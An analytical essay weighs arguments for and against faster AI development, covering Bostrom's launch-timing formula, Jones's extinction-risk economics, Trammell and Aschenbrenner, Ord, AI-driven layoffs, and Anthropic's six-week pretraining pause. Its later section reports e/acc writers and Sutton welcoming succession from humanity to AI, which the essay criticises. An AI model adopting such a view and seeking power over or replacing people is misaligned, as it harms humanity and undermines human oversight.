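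The milder claim, that people will die because of delay, may well be true. It depends on the assumptions that AI will find cures much sooner than people would without it, that delaying AI by a year delays the cures by a year, and that patients will get them. The last is easy to overlook. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the 1950s, but it still kills more than a million people a year.

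### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026) gives the most careful version of the argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, so not building it is dangerous too. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

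Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If a successful superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Let x be the chance that launching it kills everybody. Launching it now, instead of never, raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97 per cent

The limit depends heavily on the medicine. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, it would fall to 33 per cent.

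Average life expectancy can also rise even if most people die. If the launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gave the rest 1,400 years each, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. A launch also differs from surgery that a patient chooses for himself, because it would put a healthy child at risk for the sake of others, including a dying man of 80. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy.

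### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also works out the best time to launch. Waiting lets safety researchers reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. The best wait in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of catastrophe today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), and m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400). The speed of safety progress, r, is about 0.105 if researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

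If the starting risk is 20 per cent, waiting a year lowers it to 18 per cent. The chance of success rises from 80 to 82 per cent, an improvement of one part in 40, but one person in 40 dies during that year. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the formula gives a best wait of only eight months. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, the first year raises the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent. That improvement of one part in ten is much larger than the loss from deaths, and the best wait is 9.4 years.

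The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the starting risk at 20 per cent. The first three rows match Bostrom's results, and the rest come from putting different numbers into his formula.

| Assumption | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work removes 10% of the risk a year | 19% | 8 months |
| It removes 50% a year | 3% | 2.6 years |
| It removes 1% a year | 69% | None |
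| 10% a year, but other medicine halves the death rate first | 10% | 6.6 years |
| 10% a year, but AI adds only 20 years of life | 6% | 10.8 years |
| 10% a year, but only humanity's survival counts | 1% | 29 years |

In the last row, m₀ is the yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity, rather than the death rate. It is set at 0.1 per cent, and a successful AI removes that danger. The calculation no longer counts individual deaths, and the wait grows from eight months to 29 years. This change matters more than any other in the table, and whether to make it is a moral question that AI research cannot settle.

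The strangest result is in the third row, where safety research achieves almost nothing. Under the formula, the best choice is then to launch immediately, despite a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, because waiting would barely reduce that risk. Most people would instead conclude that they needed better safety research.

Bostrom doubts that safety work will progress at a steady rate. Like Christiano, he expects researchers to learn most once they have a dangerous system to study, and he adds that they could use the system itself to help. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan works only if the people in charge can still pause then, with competitors close behind and a very valuable product ready to sell.

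### What wealth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept to get rich. In the simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of ending humanity. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times that. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 per cent of consumption and an expected loss of 6 per cent, so it is worth having. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the expected loss would be 12 per cent, and people should never start using AI.

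As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to extra money. They should stop accepting the risk from AI once a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. If each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction as the one before, they reach that point after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have taken a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the satisfaction from extra income declines somewhat faster, as economists often assume, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have taken a 4 per cent chance.

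In a second model, where extra money loses its appeal at that faster rate, Jones finds that people should accept a one-off extinction risk of about 5 per cent for rapid growth alone, but 29 per cent if AI also halves the death rate. The acceptable risk is higher because an extra year of life doesn't lose value as people get richer in the same way that extra money does.

In Jones's model, caring more about future people lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. If AI also lengthens lives, caring more about them raises the acceptable risk, which can exceed 90 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. The model compares using AI with never using it, so this result is a weaker argument for speed than it may seem. If people could have the same medicine 20 years later at a much lower risk, almost all of those future generations would still benefit. Jones notes that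 it may be best to delay while the risk can still be reduced.

### Hurrying through the dangerous part

A different argument for speed appeals to people who care mostly about the distant future. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stopping technological progress is not safe if dangerous technology already exists. If technology stayed as it is today, the world would still face a chance of nuclear war every year, indefinitely. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a 0.5 per cent risk of extinction each year. The chance of surviving it is 82 per cent if it lasts 40 years and 90 per cent if it lasts 20.

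They add that richer societies will give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as countries develop, as some kinds of pollution have, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner.

But the danger may come from inventing things instead of from living with them. If ten inventions each have a 2 per cent chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all ten is 82 per cent at any pace. Haste could also make each one riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this by letting the yearly danger rise with the speed of progress, v, raised to a power ζ. Without any safety policy, the total danger over a given stretch of progress is then proportional to:

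v^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 0, doubling the speed halves the total danger. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference, and if ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the danger. AI companies that cut short their testing to beat a rival are probably at the upper end of this range.

The main result also concerns speeding up all technology together. Speeding up AI alone might bring new weapons forward without the defences against them. One reader's post, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, objects that people could instead lower the peak danger by spending more on safety without growing any faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner don't oppose regulation. In their model, growth makes people safer largely because it hastens strict rules. They write that their paper doesn't support Andreessen's view if he means that rules should never be strict. In a later version (2025), they conclude that the safest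 rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high.

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord finds a gap in the general case for speed. If all progress jumped ahead by one year, the effect would depend on how humanity ends. If it ends on a fixed date, for example when an asteroid hits, people would skip a year at today's standard of living and gain one at the final, much higher standard. But if it ends through something it invents, the end would also come a year sooner, so people would lose a year and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets you to the best songs sooner but doesn't add any.

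Suppose the final years would be ten times as good as the present one. Moving progress forward then gains nine years' worth of present life if the end date is fixed, and loses one if it isn't. So it is worth doing if the chance that the date is fixed is more than 10 per cent. Ord thinks this reply is promising. He claims only that nobody can call faster progress good without a view on how humanity will end, not that progress is bad. Lacking such a view is especially awkward when arguing for faster AI, because AI is one of the inventions most likely to bring that end about.

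### The people who lose their jobs

Extinction may never happen, but some people have already lost work to AI. Andreessen's answer, reported in another Fortune article (2023), is that technology creates work by expanding what people can do. National figures so far give him some support. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 that month, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies had blamed on AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the well over a million people US employers lay off in an ordinary month.

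The count of job cuts attributed to AI may be too high or too low. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, while a graduate whom nobody hires isn't counted. Goldman thinks AI is holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs above the usual trend. The net effect on jobs may therefore be positive, but few graphic designers will become electricians, and much of the construction work will end when the data centres are finished.

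When people call the harm from job loss temporary, they usually mean the harm to the economy, which may pass sooner than the harm to workers. In a 1993 study, the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the 1980s were still earning about 25 per cent less several years later.

Compensation would be affordable at the present scale. Giving each of the 208,000 workers a year's pay of $50,000 would cost about $10 billion, or 2 per cent of the data-centre spending that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025. But no American law requires AI companies to pay it. The federal programme that retrained workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade never covered automation, and it stopped accepting new applications in 2022. Job losses are a side effect of faster AI, not a means to it, and someone who wants faster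 AI can consistently support a similar programme for the workers it displaces. Someone who opposes any compensation is asking designers and call-centre workers to bear the losses while everybody else gains.

### Writers who welcome replacement

A few writers consider the loss of humanity's place in the world acceptable or even good. Verdon and bayeslord write in their founding *Notes* that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They want intelligence and consciousness to spread, in flesh or silicon. They respond to the worry that machines might be intelligent but feel nothing by arguing that conscious minds would outcompete such "zombies". Nobody knows whether that is true. If it isn't, the universe could fill with machines that have no experiences, which would be a failure even by Verdon and bayeslord's own standard.

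Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on how machines learn by trial and error, goes further. Introducing a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he wrote that people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument: no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

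The first step is true, but governments without a common ruler still banned the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. The last is less certain than it sounds, since the smartest people seldom run countries. Even if all four steps hold, they show only what will happen, not whether we should accept it. Accelerationists themselves want to cure death, even though it has been inevitable so far.

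Sutton also suggests that people could think of AIs as their offspring. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same comparison in the 1990s, calling intelligent machines our "mind children" and hoping that humans would "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Many parents are glad to leave the world to their children, but they expect to live out their own lives first, so the comparison doesn't justify AIs killing people to take their place. A gradual succession that everyone accepted would be far easier to defend than one that a few companies brought about without asking everyone else.

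This hope also conflicts with the argument that people will die if AI is delayed. Bostrom's case for hurrying depends entirely on saving people who are alive now. Someone who is content for machines to replace those people can't also use their deaths as the reason to hurry.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as a follow-up to a September essay in which Amodei had called for a slowdown. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's reasons, which were to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic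 said that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work and asked Congress for rules. Faisal (2026) adds in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, and will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

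Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One company can't slow an industry much while its rivals keep working, so critics of pauses can say that a company gave up six weeks to gain the world a few days.

The same estimate nearly disposes of the charge that the delay kills people. Assume, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. A delay of three days would then cost 3 × 170,000 lives, or 510,000. With about 8.2 billion people alive, it would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than:

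510,000 / 8,200,000,000 = 0.006 percentage points

That is about 1 chance in 16,000. If the whole six weeks were lost, it would be about 1 in 1,150. No one knows whether the delay achieves even this much, but Anthropic gets six weeks of safety work on its own model while the world waits only a few days.

Bostrom considers a pause by the leading company "relatively attractive", because it needs no new government agency and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He is more worried about government bans, which could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or could become permanent. These are real dangers, but a pause that ends when a rival catches up may end before the safety work is done, and a less careful rival is likely to catch up sooner. A limit shared by all competitors would fix this, and only governments can enforce one.

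### What a supporter of speed has to believe

A person can favour faster AI without hoping that anything collapses. But anyone who wants AI companies to go faster now has to believe that the danger from AI is already very small, that waiting would hardly reduce it, or that AI would remove other, greater dangers. Someone who cares only about people now alive can accept a much larger risk than someone who also counts their descendants. Anyone who leaves descendants out should say so, because the descendants can't object.

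None of these beliefs gives a reason to want a collapse. New medicines need laboratories, trials and hospitals, and Bostrom's late pause needs somebody with the authority to order it. By the reasoning that treats delay as a form of murder, a collapse that set medical research back by ten years would kill about 620 million people.
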